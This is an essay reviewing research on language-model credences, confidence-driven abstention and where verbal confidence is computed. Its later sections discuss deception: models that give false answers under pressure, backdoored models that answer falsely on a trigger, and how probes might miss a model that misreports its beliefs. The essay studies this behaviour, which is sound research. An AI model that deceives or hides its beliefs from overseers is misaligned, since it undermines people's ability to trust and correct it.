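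Most current models have had both kinds of training, so when one assigns 0.80 to the Danube claim and 0.30 to its negation, we can't tell whether it has failed to be rational or has reproduced a disagreement in its training text. To distinguish these explanations, Hofweber and colleagues suggest training models on text with a known amount of inconsistency.

They define a model's credence as the probability of "Yes" tokens divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No" tokens, the calculation that gave 0.80 in the earlier example. They leave out hedged replies such as "probably" so that researchers can test whether a model's hedges match its credence.

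If a credence is this ratio, no link between the two needs explaining. But that definition doesn't show that the ratio functions as a belief in anything else the model does. Hofweber and colleagues also accept that their definition fails for a model that can lie, since such a model may agree with a claim it believes to be false.

### When prediction is enough

Interpretationists hold that a system has mental states if it can be interpreted in terms such as believing and desiring, as DeVita describes the view in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*. The view does not require a particular internal state. If we can reliably predict what a model will do by assuming that it has a credence of 0.8, then on this view it has that credence. Attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to models is attractive, according to Lederman and Mahowald (2024), because we could then explain the models'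 behaviour as we explain that of people and animals.

Interpretationists consider successful predictions like those of Smolin and Wilder direct evidence of belief, and the demand for a mechanism mostly misplaced. DeVita objects that, by this standard, too many artificial systems would have mental states. We can predict what a thermostat will do by supposing that it believes the room is cold. An interpretationist can reply that a simpler description of the thermostat predicts its behaviour just as well, so the belief adds nothing. By the same test, attributing beliefs to a language model is justified only if doing so predicts its behaviour better than a simpler account does.

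Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models meet key conditions of several philosophical theories of internal representation. They also discuss whether the models have dispositions to act, but consider the data on this "not decisive".

### Confidence and the decision to abstain

Experiments published in 2026 supply part of the missing mechanism. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether confidence affects a model's decision to answer a question. They used 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The models were GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model, all answering without step-by-step reasoning. The experiment had four phases:

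1. Each model had to choose an answer. The researchers recorded the token probability of its choice, rescaled using separate questions, and asked in another prompt for a verbal grade of confidence in that answer.
2. The models saw the same questions with a fifth option, which allowed them to abstain.
3. The researchers altered Gemma's internal activity and measured how often it abstained.
4. They told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a given threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%.

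In the second phase, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its token probability from the first phase was the best predictor of when it would abstain, with an effect about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, its topic or the availability of related text on Wikipedia. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when this probability was about 0.77. The researchers measured the probability before they gave the model the option to abstain, so that option can't have influenced it.

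In the fourth phase, the stated threshold and the confidence from the first phase had effects of similar size on how often GPT-4o abstained. GPT-4o was more cautious than its instructions required. At 80% confidence, it abstained half the time with a threshold of only about 46%. By contrast, the models tested by Wang, Zhou and colleagues barely responded to larger penalties for wrong answers. Following a stated threshold may be easier than working one out from a penalty. But Gemma rarely abstained with the original prompt, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that worked best.

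In the third phase, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested causation. They averaged Gemma's internal activity separately over 25 questions where its confidence was high and 25 where it was low. They then added or subtracted the difference between the two averages while Gemma answered 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of these without intervention, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

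This shows that changing the internal activity changed the decision, but it is less clear that the activity represented confidence. The researchers had selected the 50 questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so the difference in activity they added could represent willingness to answer. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in how Gemma used its confidence. But they measured the shift in confidence as a change in the same gap, and Gemma abstained whenever abstaining was the most probable option, so their method almost guaranteed that they would attribute a large share of the effect to confidence.

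In all four models, stated confidence helped to predict whether the model would abstain in a separate prompt, even after accounting for token probability, so it was not the idle talk that Savage worried about. It was worse than token probability, however, at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Gemma's internal activity just before its answer accounted for 58% of the variance in the rescaled token probability and 39% of the variance in stated confidence. After controlling for this activity, the researchers found that neither measure helped much in predicting the other. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that both are "lossy readouts" of a richer internal state. The result for stated confidence is more informative because the model gave that report in response to a separate prompt, whereas it computes the token probability from the same activity, which makes that result unsurprising.

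However, the richer internal activity was no better at indicating which answers were right. It ranked a right answer above a wrong one 59% of the time, compared with 62% for the token probability. If abstention depends on two partly independent signals, a single latent belief would also leave out part of what drives the decision. Smolin and Wilder found no benefit from a second number, but they studied different decisions.

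### Where stated confidence comes from

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* examines whether a model computes its confidence only when asked for it, or computes it while answering and stores the result. In the main experiments, Gemma 3 27B read a general-knowledge question and its own answer, followed by a line break and a request for its confidence. Because the model processes each token without access to later text, any information about confidence at the line break must have formed without access to the request.

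The researchers intervened on this information in several ways:

- **Pushing it up or down.** Adding a pattern of activity typical of high or low confidence at the line break raised or lowered the stated confidence. Adding it one token later had no effect.
- **Erasing and restoring it.** When they replaced the answer with average activity, stated confidence fell to the lowest grade. Restoring the original activity at the line break alone brought some of it back.
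- **Transplanting it.** Activity from a low-confidence question lowered Gemma's confidence in its answer to a different question. Activity from another high-confidence question did not.
- **Blocking its path.** With a short prompt, preventing the last token before the report from reading the line break changed about 21% of the reports. Preventing it from reading the question and answer directly changed no more than a control did.

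These results indicate that Gemma forms its confidence around the answer, stores it just afterwards and retrieves it when asked to report it. The researchers call this the dominant route but not the only one. With a longer prompt, blocking access to the line break had no effect, possibly because the information could travel through the many tokens in between. The main findings also held for a small Qwen model and for Magistral, a reasoning model.

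Six measures based on token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variance in stated confidence, compared with 38% for the activity at the line break. Stated confidence is therefore more than a report of token probability, but it ranked a right answer above a wrong one slightly less often than token probability did (71% of the time, compared with 75%).

For stated confidence in these models, the experiments meet much of Keeling and Street's demand for a mechanism. The number a model gives depends on a state that already exists when the model is asked, so it isn't just a stock phrase. The experiments don't show that this state is a credence.

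### Why confidence in an answer is narrower than credence

Suppose someone asks Gemma whether the Danube or the Dnieper is longer, and it answers "the Danube." The stored state reflects how well that answer fits that question. If it were a credence that the Danube is longer, it should also affect what the model does when nobody has asked about the rivers' lengths, such as which boat trip it recommends. Raising it would also be expected to make the model more confident that the Dnieper is shorter and less confident that the Danube is not longer.

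The interventions were much less specific. The researchers added the same pattern of activity across many questions, and it raised confidence in whatever answer Gemma had given. If Gemma had answered "the Dnieper", it would have raised confidence in that answer. The transplants also carried confidence from one question to an unrelated one. These results suggest a general signal for "this answer is good", which may be one component of a belief but doesn't identify what the model believes.

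Of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, the evidence best supports use, because altering the state changes what a model reports, and altering similar activity changes whether a model abstains. Success across several sets of questions also gives some support for uniformity. But neither study tested whether the state obeys the rules of probability across related claims.

In a more demanding experiment, researchers would look for activity specific to the Danube claim and alter only that. They could then check, in separate conversations, whether the model's answers to a reworded question and to the negation, its bet and its choice of boat trip all shift in the expected directions. If they did, and the model's responses to unrelated claims about other rivers stayed the same, this would be much better evidence that the model has a credence in a particular proposition.

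### Deliberate misreporting

Even a model with real credences may misreport them. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.80 in the Danube claim but always acts as if it were 0.30. It states 30%, gives the negation 70%, names the Dnieper in 70 of 100 answers and refuses any bet on the Danube that is worth taking only at a credence above 0.30. A model that actually had a credence of 0.30 would produce the same outputs. The theorem in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* doesn't rule out such a misreporting model. Calibration would expose it if it misreported its credences in many claims with known answers, but it could misreport only those in claims that nobody can check.

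Some deceptive answers are easier to detect because the model reports low belief in them when asked. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked three open models how likely each of their answers was to be factually correct (belief) and how firmly they could defend it (commitment). When the models gave deceptive answers after being told to write something false, their average reported belief was 0.05 to 0.12 and their average commitment was 0.21 to 0.52. Telling them to report the highest confidence they could justify raised commitment to 0.59 to 0.85 but barely changed reported belief.

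The researchers also studied cases where models deceived without being told to lie, in scenarios with conflicting incentives or pressure. Another model judged whether each response was deceptive by reading its reasoning and answer. On two sets of scenarios with ordinary prompts, a randomly chosen deceptive response from Qwen3-32B had a lower reported belief than a randomly chosen honest one 88% and 86% of the time. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the figures were 72% and 83%. Asad and colleagues also report a detection score of 0.99 when they included instructed lies, but differences between the prompts may explain part of that score.

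When the researchers showed the models the same answers in new conversations, average reported belief was still lower for deceptive answers (0.16 to 0.56) than for honest ones (0.77 to 0.81), so the original prompt alone doesn't explain the low belief. Human readers who couldn't see the belief or commitment scores said they were more likely to follow the answer with the higher commitment in 78% of comparisons between two deceptive answers.

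These models gave misleading answers but were fairly honest about whether the answers were true. A model could misreport both to avoid detection, so the results do not show that the method would catch such a model.

The method failed in a second experiment, on models trained to answer yes-or-no questions falsely whenever the prompt contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a female name. With that trigger, a Gemma model and a Qwen model reported average beliefs of 0.84 and 0.87 in their false answers. The Qwen model's confidence separated false answers from correct ones no better than chance. Asad and colleagues write that these models behave as though they believe the false answers. But the training might instead have taught them to give a false report along with the false answer, and we can't tell from their outputs which happened.

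### What internal activity can add

A model's internal activity provides a check that does not depend on what the model writes. A researcher could train a probe on claims that the model has no reason to misreport, then use it on claims that the model might misreport. If the probe gives the Danube claim 0.80 and the model's written answer is 0.30, the researcher has a reason to investigate the difference.

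A report of 95% alongside a probe estimate of 0.80 does not prove that the model is lying. The probe may track a property that only coincides with truth, as the negation tests showed. Its estimate may also not be a credence, because training a probe on correct answers can remove the model's overconfidence from its estimate, just as recalibration can. The model could therefore be honest but overconfident.

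The model may not use what the probe detects. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* found information about confidence at several tokens where changing the activity did not affect the confidence the model reported. Asad and colleagues could detect from Qwen's activity whether a response was deceptive, with scores between 0.92 and 0.96, but found no evidence that this signal was active while the model was writing the response. Detecting deception in a finished response therefore does not show that the model knew the response was deceptive while writing it.

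A method that detects one kind of lie may not work as well on another. Asad and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Cooney, Africa and Irving in which detectors based on internal activity were much less reliable on models trained to lie than on models told to lie. Models trained to lie are also more worrying, because they can deceive without any visible instruction.

Comparing internal activity with and without the trigger could help explain the false answers in the second experiment. If the trigger also reversed the internal state that the model normally uses to distinguish true claims from false ones, a change of belief would be the better explanation. If that state stayed the same while the answer and the reported belief changed, misreporting would be more likely. Researchers would first have to identify the state and show, by altering it, that the model relies on it.

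Suppose a mentalist finds an internal state corresponding to 0.80 in the model that acts as if its credence in the Danube claim were 0.30. The mentalist has a good case for calling that state the model's belief only if the state affects what the model does, such as which false statements it chooses or how it acts when it expects no one to check. A state that never affected any output would fail Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use.
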